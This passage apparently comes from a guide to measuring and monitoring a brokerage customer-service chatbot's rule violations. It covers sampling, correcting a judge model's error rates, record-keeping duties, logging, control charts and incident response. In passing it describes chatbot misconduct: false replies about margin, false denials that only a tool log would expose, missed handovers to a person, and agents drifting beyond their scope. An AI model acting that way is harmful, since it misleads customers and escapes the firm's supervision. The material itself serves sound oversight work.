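| 3 | 0.10% | 0.26% | 129 |
| 10 | 0.33% | 0.57% | 283 |

Reviewers would need to find no violations in about 30,000 conversations to lower the limit to 0.01%. Reading even 3,000 conversations takes 250 hours at five minutes each.

The limit also assumes that the reviewers notice every violation. If they miss half, the true limit is about twice as high.

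### Sampling more where a violation does more harm

With a random sample of 3,000 conversations, reviewers spend time on each subject in proportion to how often customers ask about it. If margin questions make up 4% of conversations, the sample will include only about 120. Finding no violations in those 120 gives an upper limit on the violation rate of about 2.5%, or 49 of the month's 2,000 margin conversations. That isn't very reassuring, because a false reply about margin can cost a customer more than their deposit.

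Stratified sampling divides the conversations into groups, called strata, and samples each at its own rate. The brokerage could read 1,000 of the margin conversations and 2,000 of the other 48,000. If it found no violations, the limit for margin would fall to about 0.3%, or six conversations a month, while the limit for everything else would rise from about 50 conversations to 72. This seems a good trade-off if the violations outside margin are mostly less serious.

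Once reviewers do find violations, each stratum has to count according to its share of all conversations, not its share of the sample. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 margin conversations contain a violation (1%), and 2 of the other 2,000 (0.1%). The sample as a whole has a rate of 12/3,000, or 0.4%, but the estimate for the month is

0.04 × 1% + 0.96 × 0.1% = 0.136%

which is about 68 conversations. Software that sorts conversations by subject will put some margin conversations into the wrong stratum. This doesn't bias the overall estimate, because the brokerage samples both strata, but the figure for margin covers only the conversations that the software recognised.

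The US Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) used this method to check the IRS's telephone support. For *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues* (2026), auditors listened to 200 recorded calls from two groups of telephone lines and found that 26% fell short of service standards. The estimates were 18% for the first group and 34% for the second, with wide 95% intervals of roughly 8% to 37% and 21% to 48%. Weighting the two estimates by the number of callers gives an overall rate of 28%, because most people had called the second group.

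Pinterest gives each post its own chance of selection, based on its views and a risk score from another model, then weights each sampled post by the inverse of that chance. In three policy areas, samples drawn this way contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples of the same size drawn by views alone. The brokerage could use its guardrails' scores in the same way. Alerts can then help estimate the violation rate, as long as conversations without alerts also have a known chance of selection.

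The brokerage shouldn't weight selection too heavily by the risk score. If a conversation had one chance in 1,000 of being selected and contains a violation, it counts as 1,000 violating conversations and dominates the month's estimate. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, moderate use of the risk score made the confidence interval 46% narrower than selection by views alone. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval almost three times as wide as it was with moderate use.

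### How accurate judge models are

A judge model can grade 10,000 conversations in the time a person needs for a few dozen, but it misses some violations and flags some compliant conversations. The brokerage therefore needs to know the judge's sensitivity (the share of violations it catches) and specificity (the share of compliant conversations it clears).

*CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 318 simulated conversations with airline, healthcare and insurance contact centres. The researchers took real companies' guidelines and secretly altered some of them for the agent to follow, so they knew which replies were violations. GPT-5 flagged 78% to 84% of the violating replies, depending on the industry, and Gemini 3 Pro flagged 91% to 95%. To get a whole conversation right, a judge had to name the applicable guideline and give the correct verdict for every reply. No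 judge did this for more than 57% of the conversations in any industry.

These figures probably understate how well the judges would do on ordinary violations, because Yang and colleagues kept altered guidelines that had already fooled a judge. Their analysis of GPT-5's errors is more useful. GPT-5 was too strict with compliant replies, for example demanding exact wording where the guideline allowed a paraphrase, and too lenient with violations. In the airline conversations, it often accepted behaviour that resembled what the guideline required, such as continuing to help when the agent should have transferred the customer to a person. A judge with this weakness would miss violations of R5.

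Training on examples improved detection more than model size did. A small model that Yang and colleagues trained on airline conversations flagged 87% to 89% of the violating replies, a higher share than GPT-5 flagged in each of the three industries.

Some judges are far worse. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, used one to grade a flight-booking agent on four rules that require some interpretation, such as getting explicit confirmation before changing a booking. Two of the researchers then labelled the same cases themselves and disagreed on only one. On the other 207, the judge compared with them as follows:

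| | People found a violation | People found none |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged | 38 | 121 |
| Judge cleared | 4 | 44 |

The judge's sensitivity was 90%, but its specificity was only 27%. It flagged 77% of the cases, while people found violations in 20%. For the confirmation rule, none of its flags was correct. The judge gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time when it graded the same conversations repeatedly, so a consistency check alone would not have revealed these errors.

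Judges tend to do better on factual questions than on matters of tone. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) evaluated an agent that sorts customers' cases in a regulated business, and found that automated grades agreed with people's 76% to 92% of the time on objective criteria but only about 60% of the time on qualities such as empathy. On companies' custom rules of behaviour, *Pluralistic Behavior Suite* (2025) found a kappa of 0.51 between judge and people, compared with 0.73 among people. Pinterest's judge came much closer to human performance after the company refined the judge's instructions against examples that policy experts had labelled.

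### Correcting the judge's rate

If a share p of conversations contain a violation, and the judge has sensitivity s and specificity c, the share it flags is

flagged = p × s + (1 − p) × (1 − c)

The first term is the violations it catches, and the second is its false alarms. Solving for p gives

p = (flagged + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for judge models.

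Suppose the brokerage's judge flags 3% of 10,000 conversations, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. The corrected rate is

(0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.88 ≈ 1.1%

About 114 conversations contain a violation, and the judge flags 102 of them. The other 198 of its 300 flags are false alarms. Without the correction, the brokerage would report almost three times the true rate.

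The base-rate problem also applies here. A judge with 98% specificity would flag 2% of conversations even if the chatbot never broke a rule. Dobi and colleagues point out that at a true rate of 0.1%, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% nearly doubles the measured rate, while missing a tenth of the violations lowers it by only a tenth. Pinterest therefore tunes its judge mainly to avoid false alarms and, as a rule of thumb, applies the correction once the false-alarm rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate.

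The formula can also give a negative rate. If the judge flagged only 1.5% of conversations, the corrected rate would be −0.6%. The true rate may then be close to zero, and the judge's specificity may be higher than the brokerage thinks.

### Where the error rates come from

To measure sensitivity and specificity, people have to label conversations that the judge has also graded. Suppose they find violations in 100 conversations, of which the judge flagged 90, and none in another 500, of which it cleared 490. These labels give the 90% and 98% in the example, but both figures are themselves estimates. According to Lee and colleagues, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

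[ f(1 − f)/n + (1 − p)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + p² × s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s + c − 1)²

Here n is the number of conversations the judge graded, f the share it flagged, m₀ the number people labelled compliant and m₁ the number they labelled as violations. For the brokerage, the standard error (the square root of the variance) is about 0.73 percentage points. A simple 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so it runs from 0 to 2.6%, and the brokerage can't rule out that its chatbot never breaks a rule.

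More than 90% of this variance comes from the second term, the uncertainty about specificity. Having the judge grade another 40,000 conversations would therefore barely narrow the interval. Labelling 5,000 compliant conversations instead of 500 would narrow it to between 0.6% and 1.7%, if the judge again cleared 98% of them. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling a small pilot set, perhaps ten conversations of each type, and using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels. Their own interval also adjusts for small samples.

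The labelled conversations must resemble the ones the judge will grade. Violations from the red team are easy to collect, but the judge may detect them more or less often than ordinary ones. People also have to label some of the conversations that the judge cleared, because otherwise the violations it missed would not be counted and its sensitivity would appear to be 100%.

There is a cheaper design that doesn't need separate error rates. The brokerage can treat the judge's verdicts as two strata. People read all 300 flagged conversations and find 102 violations. They also read 1,000 of the 9,700 cleared conversations, chosen at random, and find one. That one stands for 9.7 violations, so the estimate is

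(102 + 9.7) / 10,000 ≈ 1.1%

with a 95% upper limit of about 1.5%. This takes 1,300 readings instead of more than 5,000, and because the labels come from the same month's conversations, the brokerage doesn't have to assume that the judge is as accurate as it was before.

That assumption can fail badly. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) checks the judge using the denominator of the correction, sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. The correction divides any error in the flagged share by this number. In the brokerage's example it is 0.88, so errors hardly grow. For the flight-booking judge it was 0.17, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged share would have moved the corrected rate by almost six percentage points.

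The same judge's score can also differ widely between two chatbots. Fiedler measured a score of 0.18 for Gemma 4 31B when it graded one model's answers to biology questions and 0.53 when it graded another's. In these tests, a comparison that used the same judge error rates for both models ranked the worse one higher with high confidence. If the brokerage changes the model behind its chatbot, it needs new labels before it can claim that the violation rate has fallen.

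Correcting the estimated rate can't account for violations that the human reviewers miss. If they read transcripts without the tool log, they will mark false denials like those Huyut found as compliant, and the corrected rate will look more precise than it is. Their verdicts also depend on how clearly the brokerage has written its requirements, so the brokerage should first measure how well reviewers agree with each other.

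### What rate people achieve

A rate of 1.1% is hard to judge without knowing how often employees break the same rules. The largest set of figures on US brokerages comes from FINRA, whose staff reviewed retail communications that firms had to file between 2023 and 2025:

| Communications | Number reviewed | Non-compliant |
|---|---|---|
| Filed before first use | 4,501 | 24% |
| Of these, from firms in their first year | 1,295 | 69% |
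| Filed after first use | 172,898 | 10% |

The 24% rate comes mostly from new firms, which account for 889 of the roughly 1,080 non-compliant communications filed before use. Without new firms, the rate would be about 6%.

These communications had to meet the same content standards as a chatbot's replies, but they are a poor baseline in other respects. The figures include only filings that the rules require, mostly about investment funds or from new firms, so they aren't a random sample of what brokerages write. An advertisement may also contain many more claims than a chat reply, and FINRA counts it as non-compliant even for a technical fault. These differences make the rates look high. But a principal must approve each communication before the firm files it, whereas nobody approves an employee's chat messages in advance. Advertisements also can't reveal another customer's balance or ignore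 a complaint, so the figures don't cover R1 or R5.

TIGTA's recorded calls are closer to customer support. Of the 200 calls, 52 fell short, but a chatbot wouldn't have many of the problems, such as long waits on hold. In 14 calls (7%), the employee gave inaccurate information, which sometimes meant asking too few questions or transferring the caller to the wrong department. If we treat the calls as a simple random sample, the 95% interval for that rate is about 4% to 11%. In nine calls, the employee promised a transfer that never happened, much as a chatbot might break R5.

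Staff at the private companies that collect overdue taxes for the IRS did much better, with an accuracy rate of 97.8%, according to Accounting Today's *Progress, long lines and fisticuffs highlight TIGTA report*. The two groups did different work and were probably graded differently, so their results don't give a general human error rate. There is even less data on automated chats. In June 2026, TIGTA told the IRS to develop a way to measure the accuracy of its automated collection chats (Glover, 2026, *IRS Should Analyze Chatbot Applications, TIGTA Says*).

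The brokerage can also measure how often its support staff recommend a fund or leave out a risk. It can grade their written chats under the same requirements, with reviewers who don't know whether a person or the chatbot wrote the replies. Employees already handle the difficult conversations the chatbot passed to them, so the comparison would be fairer if the brokerage sent a random selection of new conversations straight to employees. If the true rates were 1% for the chatbot and 2% for employees, the brokerage would need about 2,300 conversations from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

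## Monitoring compliance after release

A brokerage can check a chatbot conversation for compliance only if it has a record of it. US rules require the brokerage to keep some records of what its chatbot writes and does. Keeping the rest is optional but very useful when something goes wrong.

### What the firm must keep

SEC Rule 17a-4 requires a brokerage to keep every communication it receives or sends "relating to its business as such" (*Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations). The rule expressly includes messages that fall under FINRA's rules on communications with the public, so it covers the chatbot's replies.

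Investment advisers have their own recordkeeping rule, 204-2 (eCFR, *Books and records to be maintained by investment advisers*). FINRA's *4511. General Requirements* sets a default retention period for FINRA-required records when no other rule specifies one.

| Record | Rule | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' messages, the chatbot's replies and any approvals of them | 17a-4 | 3 years, the first two in an easily accessible place |
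| Every version of the compliance and supervisory manuals | 17a-4 | Until 3 years after the firm stops using it |
| Any unauthorised access to customer information, and the firm's response | 17a-4 | 3 years |
| FINRA records with no other set period | 4511 | 6 years |
| An adviser's messages about advice, orders, performance or movements of money and securities | 204-2 | 5 years from the end of the fiscal year |
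| An adviser's advertisements, and anything it sends to ten or more people | 204-2 | 5 years from the end of the fiscal year in which it last used them |

The simplest policy is to keep every conversation for six years. For stored answers and manuals, the six years should start only when the firm stops using them.

Under Rule 17a-4, a brokerage that stores these records electronically must either use a format that nobody can overwrite or erase, or keep a time-stamped trail of every change and deletion from which it can recreate the original. A chat platform that deletes conversations after 30 days does not meet either requirement.

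If a chatbot vendor stores the required records, it generally has to file an undertaking with the SEC stating that the records belong to the brokerage and that it will cooperate with examiners. The brokerage is still responsible for the records, so it should agree on the undertaking with the vendor before signing the contract, or copy every conversation to its own archive.

These duties may become lighter. In a 2025 letter, *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules*, the trade association SIFMA asked the SEC to narrow the range of messages firms must keep, set a uniform three-year retention period and drop the vendors' undertakings, which some cloud providers refuse to give. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reports that the SEC planned to propose two changes to its record-keeping rules in October 2026, one of which would clarify or remove the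 "business as such" test.

### Capture comes before review

A commenter on FINRA's Notice 26-14 who had run a brokerage's message-archiving systems argued that FINRA had concentrated on the cost of reviewing communications, although a firm can't review, search or produce a message it failed to capture. In the commenter's experience, capture costs more than review and can fail without warning when an outside platform changes its software.

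A chatbot on the firm's own website is easier to record than employees' messages on a dozen outside apps, but gaps can still bias the violation rate. Suppose the chat software opens 11,500 conversations in a week and the archive receives 11,270. A random sample from the archive can't include the missing 230, or 2%. If a single fault both stops the logging and cuts off risk statements, the missing conversations could be much worse than the others. With a violation rate of 0.5% in the archive and 20% among the missing conversations, the overall rate would be

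0.98 × 0.5% + 0.02 × 20% ≈ 0.89%

The brokerage should compare the two counts every day. Rule 17a-4 already requires an electronic system to verify automatically that its storage process is complete and accurate.

### What a useful log adds

A transcript shows what the chatbot wrote but seldom why. For that, the firm needs a log of each step:

| Log entry | What staff can find out from it |
|---|---|
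| The full prompt and the version of the system prompt | Which instructions the model had |
| The retrieved passages, with each document's version | Whether the error came from a document |
| The exact model version and its settings | Whether a problem began with an update |
| The version of the policy | Which rules applied that day |
| Every draft, with each guardrail's version, score and decision | Whether a check missed the violation or never ran |
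| Tool calls, their arguments and results | What the chatbot did, whatever it told the customer |
| The text that appeared on the customer's screen | Whether the whole reply arrived |

Suppose the chatbot tells a margin customer, "You can't lose more than you deposit." The log might show that the software retrieved a new help page about cash accounts, and that the verifier checked the draft against the same page and passed it. Staff would then know to correct the page and could search for every other conversation in which the software retrieved it. With only transcripts, they would have to search for the false sentence, which the model may have worded differently each time.

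Such a log contains a lot of private information. The brokerage should limit who can read it and keep passwords and security codes out of it.

### FINRA's suggestions on AI

FINRA's 2026 annual oversight report, published in December 2025, has a new section on generative AI. In *GenAI*, FINRA lists practices that firms "may want to consider". One is testing a tool's privacy, integrity, reliability and accuracy. Another is continually monitoring prompts and outputs, which may include storing logs of both, tracking which model version the firm used and when, and having people review outputs and check regularly for errors and bias. For agents, FINRA suggests considering how to monitor their access to systems and data, where a human should oversee them, how to track their actions, and how to restrict what they can do.

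FINRA also notes that if a firm relies on generative AI for supervision, its procedures may address the model's integrity, reliability and accuracy. This applies to the brokerage's judge model and verifier as well as its chatbot, so the log should record which version of the judge graded each conversation.

The 2027 edition followed on 7 December 2026. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that 25% of member firms have now told FINRA that they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. That figure covers every kind of use. In the 2026 edition, the most common use was summarising documents and extracting information from them, so the share of firms with a chatbot that answers customers may be much lower.

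Almazora reports that FINRA is concerned about agents that drift beyond their intended scope and compound their own errors. The suggested safeguards include narrow access to systems, detailed activity logs and "clear shutdown authority". They also include denying agents access to trading, payment and account-modification systems, which would rule out the chatbot's refund tool. The brokerage could instead have the chatbot prepare each refund for an employee to approve with one click. If the brokerage keeps automatic refunds, it should record its reasons, including the $50 limit that the payment system enforces.

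None of these suggestions is a new rule. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a January 2026 post about agents, includes a disclaimer that it neither creates new requirements nor relieves firms of existing ones. Outside advisers sometimes use stronger language. In *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI*, the law firm Snell & Wilmer says that outputs alone are insufficient and that firms "must preserve the underlying telemetry", the record of an automated system's intermediate steps.

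Rule 17a-4 doesn't mention model versions, retrieved passages or drafts that a guardrail blocked. Customers' messages and the replies they receive are clearly communications, but a draft that never left the firm's software is harder to classify. The brokerage should still keep the full log, because Rule 3110 requires reasonably designed supervision, and a firm that couldn't explain how its chatbot misled a customer would struggle to show that its supervision met that standard.

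### A weekly routine

The brokerage handles about 11,500 conversations a week. Code checks all of them for breaches of R1 and R2, and staff can divide the rest of the work into four parts.

Each week, software draws a random sample of 2,000 from all that week's conversations, and the judge model grades them. People read every conversation the judge flags. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of compliant conversations, they read about 50 flagged conversations a week, which takes just over four hours. Each week they also read 100 randomly chosen conversations that the judge cleared. These add up to 1,300 a quarter and let the firm estimate how many violations the judge misses.

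**High-risk subjects.** Reviewers read extra conversations about margin, options and retirement accounts, and ones where a guardrail blocked a draft or a customer failed the identity check. Identity checks deserve particular attention because FINRA has seen a notable increase in account takeovers over the past year, according to Almazora. Violations found this way need fixing, but they don't count towards the weekly rate.

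**Complaints.** Staff read the chat behind every complaint about the chatbot. When a customer complains by phone or letter, staff also check whether the customer had already complained to the chatbot, since this is one of the few ways to find a missed handover under R5.

**A fixed test set.** The release test should run whenever a document changes, just as it does for a new model, system prompt, policy or tool, because editing a help page can alter the chatbot's answers as much as editing a prompt can. Whoever edits the help pages needs a way to start the test. A smaller set of perhaps 50 cases should also run every week, because a vendor may update a model without telling its customers.

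Staff document all these reviews as Rule 3110 requires.

### A control chart for the violation rate

The number of violations in the weekly sample will vary by chance. A control chart, a method from factory quality control, helps staff judge when a change is probably not due to chance. They plot each week's rate and investigate if it crosses a limit, usually three standard deviations from the average rate.

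Suppose people have confirmed violations in 0.5% of sampled conversations over several stable months. In a sample of 2,000, they should find 10 a week on average. If p is the normal rate and n the number of graded conversations, the upper limit is

p + 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.005 + 3 × √(0.005 × 0.995/2,000) ≈ 0.97%

Nineteen violations (0.95%) stay below the limit and 20 (1%) cross it.

If nothing has changed, the chance of 20 or more in a given week is about 0.34%, so the chart will raise a false alarm roughly once every six years. But a firm that keeps 20 such charts, for different rules and subjects, has about a 6.5% chance of at least one false alarm each week if the charts are independent, or roughly one every 15 weeks. The firm should chart only the overall rate and a few serious risks, or set wider limits for the other charts.

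Smaller samples make the chart less useful. With 200 conversations a week, the firm would expect one violation, and four would cross the limit. It would have a false alarm about once a year and would take about seven weeks on average to notice that the violation rate had doubled, compared with about two weeks for a sample of 2,000 conversations a week.

There is also a lower limit, three standard deviations below the normal rate, at about 0.027%. Only a week with no violations falls below it, since a single violation is already a rate of 0.05%. At the normal rate, this would happen by chance in about one week in 23,000. A broken log or judge is a much more likely cause than a sudden improvement.

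Staff shouldn't wait for the chart before responding to a serious violation. If the chatbot shows one customer's balance to another, they should act that day, even if the weekly rate is normal.

### Slow drift

If the violation rate rises from 0.5% to 0.7%, the expected weekly count rises from 10 to 14. The chance of counting 20 or more is then about 8% a week, so the chart would take 13 weeks on average to raise an alarm. By then, about 300 more conversations than usual would have contained a violation.

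A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, detects small changes sooner because it adds up the excess from week to week. Let xₜ be the number of violations in week t. Staff start with a total of zero and update it each week:

Sₜ = the larger of 0 and Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 12

The 12 is halfway between the normal count of 10 and the 14 that the firm wants to detect. At the normal rate, the total keeps falling back towards zero. Suppose the alarm level is 15 and the counts begin to creep up:

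| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 13 | 14 | 15 | 13 | 16 | 14 | 15 |
| Running total | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 11 | 13 | 16 |

No week comes close to 20 violations, but the total passes 15 in the seventh week. With these settings, a rise to 0.7% triggers an alarm after about eight weeks on average. A lower alarm level would catch the rise sooner but cause more false alarms. The firm can choose a level by simulating a few thousand normal weeks.

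The firm should keep its baseline rate constant and change it only for a stated reason. If it recalculated the baseline from the most recent weeks, a slowly worsening chatbot would always look normal.

### When the judge changes

People confirm only the violations that the judge flags, so the count also depends on how many the judge catches. Suppose the judge has been catching 90% of violations and an update lowers this to 60%. The weekly count would fall from 10 to about seven, which would look like an improvement. If the true violation rate then rose by half, the count would return to 10 and look normal.

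To detect this, the brokerage can have the judge regrade the same several hundred human-labelled conversations every week. If the brokerage replaces the judge, it should run the old and new versions on the same live conversations for a few weeks and then start a new baseline. Correcting the rate for the judge's errors helps only if the brokerage has measured the new judge's error rates.

The fixed test set and the labelled conversations also help staff find the cause of an alarm:

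| Fixed test set | Judge on labelled conversations | Likely cause of a higher live rate |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | Unchanged | The model, prompt, documents or tools have changed |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Customers are asking different questions, or it was chance |
| Unchanged | Catches more violations | The judge now finds violations that it used to miss |

The table is only a starting point, because a faulty help page can mislead customers on a subject that no test case covers. Staff should read the violations before trusting the table. If 14 of the 20 violations concern margin and the software retrieved the same page each time, that page is probably the cause.

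### Responding to a violation

Suppose a reviewer finds the false margin reply on 19 March, and the log shows that the help page it was based on was published on 3 March.

The first step is to contain the problem. The software should have separate switches for a single subject, for all tools and for the whole chatbot. In this case, staff can switch off answers about margin and send those customers to an employee. If a chatbot shows account data to a stranger, staff should switch off every account tool immediately, without waiting to find the cause.

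Any support supervisor, compliance officer or on-call engineer should be able to use these switches without asking permission, and at least one of them should be on duty whenever the chatbot is running. Waiting for a manager could expose many more customers to the problem, whereas an unnecessary shutdown only adds some hours of work. Turning the chatbot back on should require both a named principal and the engineer responsible for the repair. The brokerage should also practise a shutdown in advance and plan for the roughly 1,600 conversations a day that the chatbot normally handles.

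Staff then look for everyone affected, including customers who didn't complain. They search the log for conversations in which the software retrieved the faulty page between 3 and 19 March. Suppose there are 640, and reviewers find the false statement in 130 of them. Twelve of the customers who received it have since borrowed on margin. The firm must keep the original replies in its archive.

An employee should phone the 12 first, because they may be losing money. All 130 should get a plain message that says the chatbot was wrong, gives the correct rule and names someone to contact. A message to 130 retail investors in a month is a retail communication. Even if it promotes nothing and so doesn't need prior approval, a principal should read it before it goes out, because a second mistake would be hard to explain. The firm should also decide whether, like Air Canada, it owes anyone compensation.

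Compliance staff meanwhile work out whether the firm has to report the incident. FINRA Rule 4530 requires brokerages to report certain violations and complaints. If someone gained unauthorised access to customer information, the firm may also have to notify the affected customers and state authorities. Rule 17a-4 requires the firm to keep a record of the access, the firm's response, and its investigation into whether it had to notify customers, including the basis for its decision.

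Finally, the brokerage adds the case to its tests, with the original conversation, several rewordings, and a near miss in which a customer with a cash account asks the same question and should get a different answer. The team first runs the new cases on the old version of the chatbot, to confirm that they reproduce the error, and then on the repaired one. If the verifier or the judge missed the false reply, the conversation also belongs in the labelled set used to check them.
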